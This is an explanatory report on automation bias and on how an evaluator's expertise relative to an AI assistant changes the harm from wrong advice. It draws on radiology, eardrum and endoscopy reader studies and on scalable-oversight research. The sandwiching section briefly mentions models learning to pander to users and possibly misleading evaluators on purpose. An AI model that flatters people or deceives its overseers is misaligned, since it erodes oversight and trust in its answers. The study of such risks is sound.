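# How an evaluator's expertise relative to an AI assistant affects the harm done by its wrong advice

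## Background: checking the work of an AI that may be wrong

A radiologist examines an MRI scan of the arteries in a patient's brain, alongside a copy on which software has outlined a possible aneurysm, a bulge in an artery wall that can burst and bleed. The software has mistakenly outlined an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small branch leaves a larger artery, which can look much like an aneurysm. The radiologist can dismiss the outline, ask for another scan later, or send the patient for a catheter angiogram, which is the most reliable test but is invasive and can cause complications.

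This report considers cases where an AI system, the assistant, gives advice and an evaluator, who may be a person or another model, uses it to make the final judgment. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), for example, the evaluators were nine radiologists reading scans. Assistants are sometimes wrong, and an evaluator who follows a wrong suggestion may do worse than with no suggestion at all. Researchers in medicine, psychology and AI safety want to know how much harm this does, and whether it does more harm to evaluators who know less than the assistant.

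Even good software routinely makes wrong suggestions. About 2 percent of people have a cerebral aneurysm. Suppose the software catches 95 percent of aneurysms and wrongly flags 10 percent of the people who have none. Among 1,000 people, 20 have an aneurysm and the software flags 19 of them, but it also flags 98 of the 980 who don't. It classifies about 90 percent of the patients correctly, but about five out of six of its alarms are false.

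### Reader studies

Most of the clinical evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians (the readers) judge the same cases under different conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends a version with many readers and cases for validating a new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, a paper on the statistics of medical device trials. Such a study needs a right answer for every case, known as the reference standard, which often comes from experts separate from the readers.

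Kim and colleagues chose 20 scans. The software had drawn at least one false outline on ten of them and had marked only real aneurysms on the other ten. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the correct reading of each scan. Every reader read each scan twice, once with the software's outlines and once without, at least four weeks apart so that the memory of the first reading would fade. Each session included some scans with outlines and some without. For each stretch of artery, the reader gave a rating from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). Comparing a reader's ratings of the same harmless spot with and without the false outline shows how the outline affected that reader's judgment. The readers did not know the study's design or the mix of cases. Before they began, the researchers showed them five examples in which the software was right, to build some trust in it.

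Half of these scans carried a false alarm, a much higher share than in ordinary practice. Researchers include so many because they would otherwise need a very large number of scans to collect enough errors. This design is a good way to test whether wrong advice can mislead a reader, but it can't reliably show how often that happens in a working hospital, where errors are rarer and a patient's health depends on the answer.

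Researchers also report accuracy separately for the cases on which the assistant was right (AI-right cases) and those on which it was wrong (AI-wrong cases). The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of cases on which the assistant is right, *g* the rise in the evaluator's accuracy on those cases once the advice is in view, and *l* the fall in accuracy on the AI-wrong cases. The change in overall accuracy is

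*p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

A hypothetical evaluator working alone gets 80 percent of cases right, both where the AI assistant is right and where it is wrong. The assistant is right 90 percent of the time. With its advice, the evaluator's accuracy rises to 95 percent on AI-right cases and falls to 40 percent on AI-wrong cases. Overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 40 = 9.5 percentage points. If a trial published only this average, it would look like a success, and readers would not learn that wrong advice had halved the evaluator's accuracy on AI-wrong cases. With an assistant this accurate, the average rises whenever the loss on AI-wrong cases is less than nine times the gain on AI-right cases.

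Something similar happens with real readers. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, found that software raised the share of abnormal findings that 13 physicians detected from 54.2 to 88.5 percent. But in the 12 percent of cases where the software was wrong, the physicians went along with 70 percent of its misses and 76 percent of its false alarms. Some of the authors work for the software's maker. These figures also don't show how many errors the advice caused, because a physician who agreed with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. Establishing that requires the same physician's unaided answer on the same image.

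*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice, describes another weakness of averages. Someone who accepts everything a very accurate assistant suggests will get a high score without once telling good advice from bad. Figures on how often people agree with the assistant, or change their minds after seeing its advice, also don't show whether people can tell good advice from bad unless the researchers record whether the advice was correct.

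### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice more than the evidence about its reliability warrants. The idea comes from aviation research, and researchers later documented the same tendency among clinicians using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

Wrong advice from an AI assistant can lead an evaluator into two kinds of error. In a commission error, the evaluator acts on a false alarm or a wrong instruction without checking it properly, or despite signs that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist orders a catheter angiogram because the software outlined an infundibulum, a normal widening of an artery, as an aneurysm. In an omission error, the evaluator misses a problem because the assistant missed it too, as when the software fails to outline a real aneurysm and the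 radiologist moves on. The radiologist can check a false outline by examining the marked spot, but catching a missed aneurysm means searching the whole scan without relying on the software.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment built around both errors. Eighty undergraduates used a simplified flight simulator, where they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and responded as their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so following the aid when it contradicted a gauge was clearly a mistake.

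The students who worked without the aid are just as important to the design, because people also miss events on their own. Omissions are evidence of automation bias only if people with the aid miss more of these events than people who never had it. The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made the same comparison for software that warns of prescribing errors. It compared the errors participants made when a warning was faulty or failed to appear with the errors made in a control condition with no warning system.

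Omission errors are closely related to complacency, which occurs when other tasks compete for the attention needed to monitor the automation. Researchers long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews the experiments on both and proposes a single model to explain them.

Whether a particular error shows *bias* is harder to settle in a hospital than in Skitka's simulator, because the radiologist has no gauge that is always accurate. If the software is better than the radiologist at spotting aneurysms, following it may be a sensible policy that still produces occasional errors. The definition of bias depends on what the evidence "warrants", which in turn depends on the skill of both the radiologist and the software. People also sometimes reject advice they should have taken, but those who count on a human check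 worry more about the tendency to defer. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, cautions that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to exercise oversight.

### Expertise as a possible moderator

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of an effect. Here, the effect is the change in accuracy that wrong advice causes, and the candidate moderator is expertise.

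This is different from experts simply being more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wrong advice lowers inexperienced readers' accuracy from 70 percent to 40, and experts' from 85 to 55. The experts do better in both conditions, but each group loses 30 points, so on this measure experience has not moderated the effect. If the experts had dropped only to 75, a loss of 10 points, experience would have moderated it. A study therefore has to measure the drop within each group, not just compare the groups' scores when the advice is wrong.

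Kim and colleagues grouped their readers into residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology, board-certified radiologists, and board-certified neuroradiologists. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also used three levels of experience. Such comparisons are limited because researchers can't assign experience at random. The senior readers are also older, and they may differ from the residents in confidence or in how they work. Kim and colleagues also had only three readers at each level, so one person's habits could change the results for a whole group.

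Most of the evidence on this point nevertheless comes from medicine. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so those experiments offer little basis for comparing novices with experts.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

People who help train AI models are in the same position as clinicians. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by having people rate or compare a model's answers and then pushing the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, and where they can't, the model may learn to produce answers that only look good. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of research needs, gives the familiar example of a chatbot that learns to pander to its users' opinions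 because users approve.

Scalable oversight is the attempt to make such judgments reliable. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires, which at the time described mainly future systems. An older definition, from 2016, concerned how to make a limited amount of human oversight sufficient for training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and notes that there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight methods in production.

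The evaluator in this second setting can be a paid rater who helps train a model. Once the model is in use, the evaluator is often just a person deciding whether to accept one answer from one model, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. The evaluator can also be a weaker language model judging a stronger one, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A language model's output is harder to score than an outline on a scan. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) observes that an answer can be partly correct, and that models state fabrications as fluently and confidently as facts.

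Methods of scalable oversight are hard to test when the model is better than everyone available to supervise it, because nobody can check whether the supervisors got it right. In 2021, the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, and the ordinary people act as the supervisors.

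Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts question, prompt or retrain the model until they are convinced that it does the task reliably. They cannot consult the experts or anything the experts have written. Then the experts grade the result. In the outer loop, the researchers use the grades to improve the method and run the procedure again. The aim is a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt without expert help, because people would be in that position with a model that surpassed the experts too.

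Cotra gives a medical example. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with much that is outdated or debunked. A group of people with no medical training must get it to give only appropriate advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. This could fail because a model can be consistently wrong.

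The experts in a sandwiching experiment serve the same purpose as the reference standard in a reader study. Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version in which a stored answer key replaces the experts, which makes the two designs even more alike. The main difference is the evaluator's expertise. A neuroradiologist can read a brain scan without software, and may read it better than the software does, while a sandwiching experiment depends on non-experts who lack some skill or knowledge that the task requires. Researchers in this field also have to consider that a model may mislead its evaluators on purpose, which is hardly a concern with a program that outlines aneurysms.

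There are also reasons to expect automation bias when people check an AI's work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, argue that evaluators are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe the system knows more than they do. Even a highly trained judge may start by assuming that the model is competent, because someone is paying to have it evaluated. They add that researchers have studied such biases extensively elsewhere but rarely in scalable oversight.

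Three questions remain. Does wrong advice do more harm when the evaluator has less expertise? If clinicians show this pattern, does it also hold when even the best available evaluator is weaker than the assistant? And can training or calibrated deference change this pattern? Calibrated deference means following the assistant only on cases where it is more likely than the evaluator to be right.

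## What counts as harm from wrong advice

Whether wrong advice harms novices more than experts can depend on how harm is measured. Take only the AI-wrong cases, and let *u* be the evaluator's unaided accuracy on them. The advice can change answers in two directions. The switch rate, *s*, is the share of the evaluator's would-be correct answers that turn wrong after the advice. A second quantity, *r*, is the share of would-be wrong answers that turn right. So

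aided accuracy = *u* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*) × *r*

Net loss is unaided accuracy minus aided accuracy, which works out as

net loss = *u* × *s* − (1 − *u*) × *r*

An evaluator can switch from a wrong answer to a right one after receiving wrong advice. This is rare when a question has only two possible answers, because an evaluator who starts out wrong already agrees with the assistant. With three or more answers, the assistant's wrong answer can differ from the evaluator's and prompt the evaluator to reconsider. People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

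In a hypothetical example with *r* set to zero, a novice gets 40 percent of the AI-wrong cases right alone, then gives up 70 percent of those correct answers after seeing the advice. The novice's aided accuracy is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, a net loss of 0.28. An expert gets 80 percent right alone and gives up 40 percent of those answers, which leaves an aided accuracy of 0.48 and a net loss of 0.32. The expert loses more accuracy, despite being much less susceptible to wrong advice, because the expert started with twice as many correct answers.

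Both comparisons are legitimate. A psychologist studying deference will care about the switch rate, while a hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect needs the net loss.

### The right-wrong gap

Some studies never ask evaluators to judge the cases without the AI's advice. Researchers can then report only the right-wrong gap, which is evaluators' accuracy with advice when the AI is right minus their accuracy with advice when it is wrong. Suppose a novice and an expert both score 0.80 when the AI is right, but the novice scores 0.12 and the expert 0.48 when it is wrong. The novice's gap is 0.68 and the expert's is 0.32, so the wrong advice appears to harm the novice about twice as much.

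The trouble is that the gap includes help from correct advice. If the novice's unaided accuracy was also 0.40 on the AI-right cases, correct advice added 40 points there, and those 40 points make up more than half of the novice's gap. If the expert's unaided accuracy was 0.80 throughout, correct advice added nothing, and the whole of the expert's gap is net loss. In general,

right-wrong gap = gain on AI-right cases + difference in unaided accuracy between AI-right and AI-wrong cases + net loss

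The middle term is there because the AI-wrong cases may be harder to begin with.

This reversal also occurs in real data. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students. The participants classified each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or having fluid behind it without acute infection. They then went through the same photographs in a new order, with diagnostic scores that supposedly came from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the scores, which favoured the wrong diagnosis on three photographs.

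| Clinical experience | AI-right cases, alone → aided | AI-wrong cases, alone → aided | Net loss (points) | Right-wrong gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% | 18 | 66 |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% | 16 | 57 |
| 6–10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% | 15 | 56 |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% | 20 | 51 |

Experience gave steady protection when harm is measured by the gap, but the most experienced physicians had a slightly larger net loss than the students. That difference is only two points on three photographs, which is no evidence that experience makes matters worse. The students' gap of 66 points consists of 14 points of help, 34 points of extra difficulty and 18 points of net loss. For the most experienced physicians, the figures are 16, 15 and 20. Almost all of the contrast between the two groups comes from the extra difficulty,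 because the three photographs were much harder for students, with or without advice.

A gap in accuracy between cases with correct advice and cases with wrong advice is easy to mistake for a drop in accuracy. Sánchez, for instance, writes that accuracy "fell" when suggestions were wrong in the mammography study, but the figures compare mammograms with correct suggestions to different mammograms with wrong ones.

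### Floor effects and odds

When the assistant is wrong, an evaluator can lose only the correct answers they would have given alone. Someone who would get 5 percent of these cases right alone, but copies the assistant every time, has a net loss of only 5 points. This floor effect makes weak evaluators look less susceptible to bad advice than they are. In the eardrum study, the students could lose at most 35 points, while the most experienced physicians could lose 56. A small net loss among novices is therefore weak evidence that they resist bad advice, unless they would have gotten a fair number of those cases right without the assistant.

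Wrong advice can push accuracy below chance, as far as zero. Someone guessing among three diagnoses would be right about a third of the time, and the students did about that well alone on the three photographs. When they saw the wrong advice, they scored 17 percent, because it drew them towards one particular wrong answer.

Some researchers measure the change in odds, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, instead of the change in percentage points. The invented novice's odds fall from 0.40/0.60 to 0.12/0.88, a factor of 4.9. The expert's fall from 0.80/0.20 to 0.48/0.52, a factor of 4.3. The novice therefore loses more in odds, even though the expert loses more percentage points. The eardrum data show the same pattern, with the odds falling by a factor of 2.6 for students and 2.3 for the most experienced physicians.

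A test of whether experience moderates harm can give opposite results depending on whether harm is measured in percentage points or in odds. Logistic regression, a common method for analysing right and wrong answers, uses odds. Percentage points are easier to convert into numbers of patients, but odds are less constrained when accuracy is already close to zero. If a study reports unaided and aided accuracy for each group, readers can calculate both measures.

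### Planted errors and real ones

Hedman and colleagues planted their errors, but other researchers use the mistakes that a working system makes, which tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. In Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether they showed signs of cancer or its precursors. Without the AI's output, the endoscopists were right 73 percent of the time on videos that the AI got right and 45 percent of the time on videos that it got wrong.

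AI and human errors overlap across many tasks. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When one unaided person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, a second unaided person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, the second person sided against it only 47 percent of the time, so its errors were often ones that people make too.

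Unaided accuracy therefore has to be measured on the same cases the AI got wrong. In the eardrum study, the AI gave wrong advice on three of the 21 photographs. Participants scored 41 percent on those three without advice and 25 percent with it, a loss of about 16 points. They scored 64 percent unaided across all 21 photographs, so using that figure as the baseline would overstate the loss as 39 points.

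Planting errors lets an experimenter show the same case with correct advice to some readers and wrong advice to others, so the cases with correct and wrong advice don't differ in difficulty. But planted errors may be unrealistic. If the assistant is wrong on an easy case, more readers would have answered correctly without it, so its advice can mislead more of them, but they are also more likely to notice the error. Because these effects oppose each other, no simple correction converts the net loss from planted errors into the net loss that real errors would cause. Planted errors can also fall on hard cases by accident. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that this happened in their study and may have inflated their measure of automation bias.

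### From conditional harm to total harm

The total harm from wrong advice depends on the assistant's error rate as well as on net loss, which is *l* in the earlier formula for overall accuracy. The estimates by Berger and colleagues imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. Wrong advice therefore lowered overall accuracy by 0.23 × 5.3 = 1.2 points and correct advice raised it by 4.2, for a net gain of about 3 points. If the AI had been right only 40 percent of the time and the conditional effects had stayed the same, the advice would have lowered overall accuracy by about a point.

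Holding the conditional effects constant is a large assumption, because people adapt to the assistant they have. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* points out that highly accurate automation makes automation bias more common. A better assistant is wrong less often, but each of its errors may be more likely to go uncaught. Total harm can still fall. If errors become a quarter as frequent and the net loss per error doubles, total harm halves. But measuring the net loss in an experiment where the assistant was wrong on a third of the cases isn't enough to predict it at an error rate of 1 percent.

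Net loss also gives every mistake the same weight. A missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan both count as one wrong answer, so a hospital would have to add its own estimate of how much harm each does.

### Study designs that can measure net loss

Researchers can find out in several ways what evaluators would have answered on the AI-wrong cases without the advice.

One design is a crossover with a washout period between the two readings, as in the aneurysm study. The order of the readings should vary so that the effects of practice and fatigue aren't confused with the effect of the advice. In the eardrum study, the unaided test always came first and the aided test followed immediately. Anything participants learned from the first test would have raised their aided scores and hidden part of the harm. Hedman and colleagues found no change in accuracy over time and judged the problem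 negligible.

A crossover also picks up ordinary inconsistency. Imagine someone who answers two-way questions by tossing a coin and never looks at the advice. On a second reading, half of this person's correct answers turn wrong and half of the wrong ones turn right. The switch rate is 0.50, though the advice had no influence at all. The net loss is 0.50 × 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.50 = 0, which is correct. A switch rate from two separate readings is thus hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people change their answers when no advice is involved. (Sorting people into strong and weak groups by the same noisy scores creates a further problem, regression to the mean.)

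Researchers can instead ask the evaluator for an answer, show the AI's advice, and let the evaluator revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 worked this way. This design measures *s* and *r* directly and leaves little time for random changes of mind. But people may cling to an answer they have already given. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and add that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgment before the AI's output appears. A radiologist whose screen already shows the software's outline, for example, has no first answer to defend, so the switch rate from a two-step experiment may well be too low for that situation.

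Randomly assigning evaluators to see the advice or not avoids the effects of both memory and commitment. The net loss is the difference between the two groups' average scores on AI-wrong cases. This design needs more participants, because individual differences no longer cancel out, and it can't show who switched. For datasets of this kind, Berger and colleagues estimated how often people accept wrong advice by dividing the difference between the groups by the largest possible change. On a two-way question, that is net loss divided by *u*, which equals the switch rate only if *r* is zero. In the eardrum study, 174 of the 322 correct answers on the AI-wrong photographs turned wrong, a switch rate of 54 percent. But 44 of the 455 wrong answers turned right, so dividing net loss by *u* would have given 40 percent.

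A study needs an unaided condition to measure the harm from wrong advice, even if it randomly varies whether the advice is right or wrong. Randomizing makes the two sets of cases equally hard, but the difference in performance between them still includes the help from correct advice.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice often focus on appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure this with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people adopt the AI's advice when they start out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong.

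Relative self-reliance is therefore 1 − *s*. The invented novice scores 0.30 and the expert 0.60, and neither score depends on how often they were right to begin with. The measure does not use *r*, because Schemmer and colleagues exclude every case where the first answer and the advice agree, reasoning that nobody can tell then whom the person was relying on. They also exclude any case where both were wrong and the person still reached the right answer, which they regard as collaboration rather than reliance.

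Two ratios can measure help and harm separately, which the right-wrong gap can't do. In an experiment that measured both, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. With plain advice, people kept 72 percent of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, a switch rate of 28 percent, but they took up correct advice in only 30 percent of the cases where their own answer was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its verdict, they took up correct advice in 39 percent of those cases, while the share of correct answers they kept barely changed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) shows why both ratios are necessary. Some of its weak question-answering teams followed too much wrong advice, while some strong teams rejected too much correct advice.

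The ratios are less reliable for comparing novices with experts. A novice's correct answers probably come from easier cases, while an expert's include harder ones, where the expert may be less confident. Their switch rates are then measured on different sets of cases, and the comparison may make novices seem more resistant to wrong advice than they are. Weak evaluators also give few correct answers, so estimates of their switch rates are noisy.

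Other measures count the same events but use a different denominator. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, takes up an older proposal to count "negative consultations", in which wrong output overrides a correct judgment. Roser and colleagues recorded 20 of these. That is 2 percent of all 1,034 decisions, 13 percent of the decisions where the AI was wrong, 16 percent of all changes of mind, or 29 percent of the decisions where the AI was wrong and the endoscopist had been right before. Only the last figure is the switch rate. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view that counts any wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was also wrong. That would give 64 percent, although in most of those cases the endoscopist was already wrong without the AI.

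Hedman and colleagues report a ratio they call "automation bias". *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses measures from the same family. Their overall value of 1.2 matches the number of correct answers that readers abandoned divided by the number they kept, or *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share abandoned. On this reading, even a value of 1 indicates harm, because half of the correct answers turned wrong. The most experienced physicians scored 0.9, which means they abandoned about 47 percent of their correct answers, and their accuracy fell by 20 points. The researchers nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions did not mislead these physicians.

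A low switch rate isn't always a sign of good judgment either, since a person who ignores all advice has a switch rate of zero. Berger and colleagues separate the two possibilities with signal detection theory, a method for telling how well people distinguish two kinds of event from how readily they respond to either. Let *H* be the rate at which people adopt correct advice that contradicts them, and *F* the rate at which they adopt wrong advice that contradicts them. Then

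discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. On average people adopted 34 percent of the correct advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of roughly 0.4. Someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad would score zero. These people mostly avoided harm by rarely changing their minds.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it judges each decision by its outcome. Under that definition, following a wrong suggestion is the same error whether the evaluator and the AI were about equally likely to be right or the evaluator was far more likely to be right. The paper instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into a part that comes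 from following the AI too often or too seldom and a part that comes from following it in the wrong cases. Net loss, by contrast, includes the harm from every switch to a wrong answer, even when following the assistant was the better choice given the information available.

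## What it means to know less than the assistant

Researchers use "expertise" for at least five different things, and an evaluator can have some of them without the others. In the eardrum study, medical students working alone got about 64 percent of all the photographs right, and physicians with up to five years in practice got about 61 percent. The physicians had more experience but were slightly less accurate.

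### Five meanings of expertise

Clinical researchers mostly measure expertise by years of practice and formal specialty, because both are easy to record. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. These studies usually separated experts from non-experts by years of experience or level of training. Years and specialty can rank the same people differently. The neuroradiologists in the aneurysm study had a specialty that the other board-certified radiologists lacked, regardless of how long each had worked.

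Whether someone is labeled an expert or a non-expert predicts little on its own about how much AI will improve their performance. In the review, 17 studies compared the two groups. Nine found about the same improvement in both, six found more among non-experts, and two found more among experts.

Unaided accuracy measures skill directly, but only on the cases the researchers chose, and it takes many cases to measure one person well. Someone whose true accuracy is 70 percent will score more than 7 points above or below that on over a third of 40-question tests.

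Evaluators also differ in whether they can spot an error in an answer they could not have produced. A patient who can't read an MRI scan may still notice that the report describes the wrong knee. The quality of work done with AI doesn't reveal this ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that two people can produce identical work with AI and still differ greatly in how well they could find mistakes in it.

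The last meaning is knowing when one's own judgment is reliable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) divides this into calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy, and sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A person who feels 70 percent sure of every answer and gets 70 percent right is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to decide which cases to leave to the assistant.

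Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measured calibration separately from accuracy. They asked 732 people to judge from photographs how likely it was that someone was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less so than the best. Among people of equal unaided accuracy, each standard deviation of better calibration raised the benefit of the AI by 20 percent. Less accurate participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so researchers who group people by accuracy are partly grouping them by how well they know their own accuracy. The study measured benefit as a gain in overall accuracy, so this result doesn't show whether well-calibrated people were better at resisting wrong advice.

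When a study compares residents with consultants (senior specialists), the two groups differ in years of practice and often in specialty. They probably also differ in unaided accuracy, which researchers can check by having both groups read cases alone. They may differ in error-spotting and self-knowledge too, but such studies rarely measure these. Other differences have little to do with skill, such as a consultant being used to having the last word. In four of the five studies on attitudes that Jackson and colleagues found, experts trusted AI less than non-experts did or thought it less helpful. Two studies found that less confident clinicians were more likely to change their answer when the AI contradicted them. A resident who follows a wrong suggestion may be unable to see what is wrong with it, or may see the problem and assume that the software is more likely to be right.

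### Relative expertise and complementary knowledge

Unlike these meanings, relative expertise takes account of how good the assistant is. In its simplest form, it is the evaluator's unaided accuracy minus the assistant's accuracy on the same cases. It can be negative for a professor working with a very good assistant and positive for a first-year resident working with a poor one.

Two evaluators with the same relative expertise can still differ in how often they are right when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and two evaluators, Anna and Ben, are each right on 70. Both have a relative expertise of −20 points, but Anna is right on none of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, while Ben is right on all ten.

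| | Right where the AI is right (90 cases) | Right where the AI is wrong (10 cases) | Total right alone | Best possible total with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70 | 0 | 70 | 90 |
| Ben | 60 | 10 | 70 | 100 |

The last column gives the results if each evaluator always chose the better of the AI's answer and their own. Anna could then do no better than copy the AI, whereas Ben could correct all its mistakes. Unlike Anna, Ben has complementary knowledge, which lets an evaluator be right on cases where the assistant is wrong.

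Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the general formula. Let *c* be the share of all cases on which the evaluator is right and the AI wrong, which was 12.7 percent in their own tests of people and a language model. Then

best possible accuracy = AI accuracy + *c*

Now let *d* be the share on which the AI is right and the evaluator wrong. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the difference in accuracy, so

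relative expertise = *c* − *d*

For Anna this is 0 − 20, and for Ben it is 10 − 30. The average gap gives only the difference between *c* and *d*, but how much an evaluator can add depends on *c* itself. It also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right on 99 cases out of 100, even Ben could add only one point.

Wrong advice can do the most harm to evaluators with the most complementary knowledge, because they lose the benefit of that knowledge when they copy the AI. If Anna and Ben both copy the AI every time, both score 90. On the cases the AI gets wrong, Anna's score doesn't change, because she would have gotten them all wrong anyway (an extreme floor effect). Ben's score on those cases falls by 100 points, because he would have gotten them all right.

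Ben would find it hard to choose correctly every time he and the AI disagree. If the questions have two possible answers, they disagree on 40 cases, and Ben is right on only ten of those. He does better than the AI only if he is right in more than half of the cases where he overrides it. For example, if he overrides it 12 times and is right on eight, he gets 94 cases right, compared with the AI's 90. If he always keeps his own answer, he gets 70.

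Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that when the AI is more accurate than the human, and the final decision follows any answer on which both agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the human's overrides are more often right than wrong. The pair did not outperform both parties in four of the seven clinical data sets they examined. In all four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, whose overrides were not more often right than wrong. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Part of the effect is arithmetic, since a more accurate AI is usually right in more of the disagreements.

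An evaluator's knowledge adds less to the AI's when the two tend to make the same errors. In the formal model of *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the more a person's information overlaps with the AI's, the narrower the range of AI ability within which the two together can outperform either alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models don't naturally make errors that complement people's on real forecasting questions, and that prompting them to err differently from people had limited success.

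### How human-AI pairs perform on average

The largest body of evidence on relative expertise compares human-AI pairs with the human or AI working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A *g* of −0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation lower than the human or AI working alone.

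Overall, the pairs did somewhat worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the human was stronger, the pair did better than either alone (+0.46). When the AI was stronger, the pair did worse than the AI alone (−0.54), although the people still did much better than they would have without it (+0.74).

These figures measure overall performance, not the harm done when the AI is wrong, and the −0.54 is poor evidence about that harm. When a person follows wrong advice, the pair makes the same mistake the AI would have made alone, so it does no worse than the AI. On tasks with right and wrong answers, a pair can do worse than the AI only in cases where the AI is right and the final answer is wrong. The shortfall therefore comes from people rejecting good advice, and bad advice could be doing almost any amount of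 harm alongside it.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. This is a hypothesis, because the experiments in which people outperformed the AI also differed from the others in their tasks and participants. Many participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told any participants the correct answers as they went along. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in those ten studies, but the evidence is tentative because none varied the feedback experimentally.

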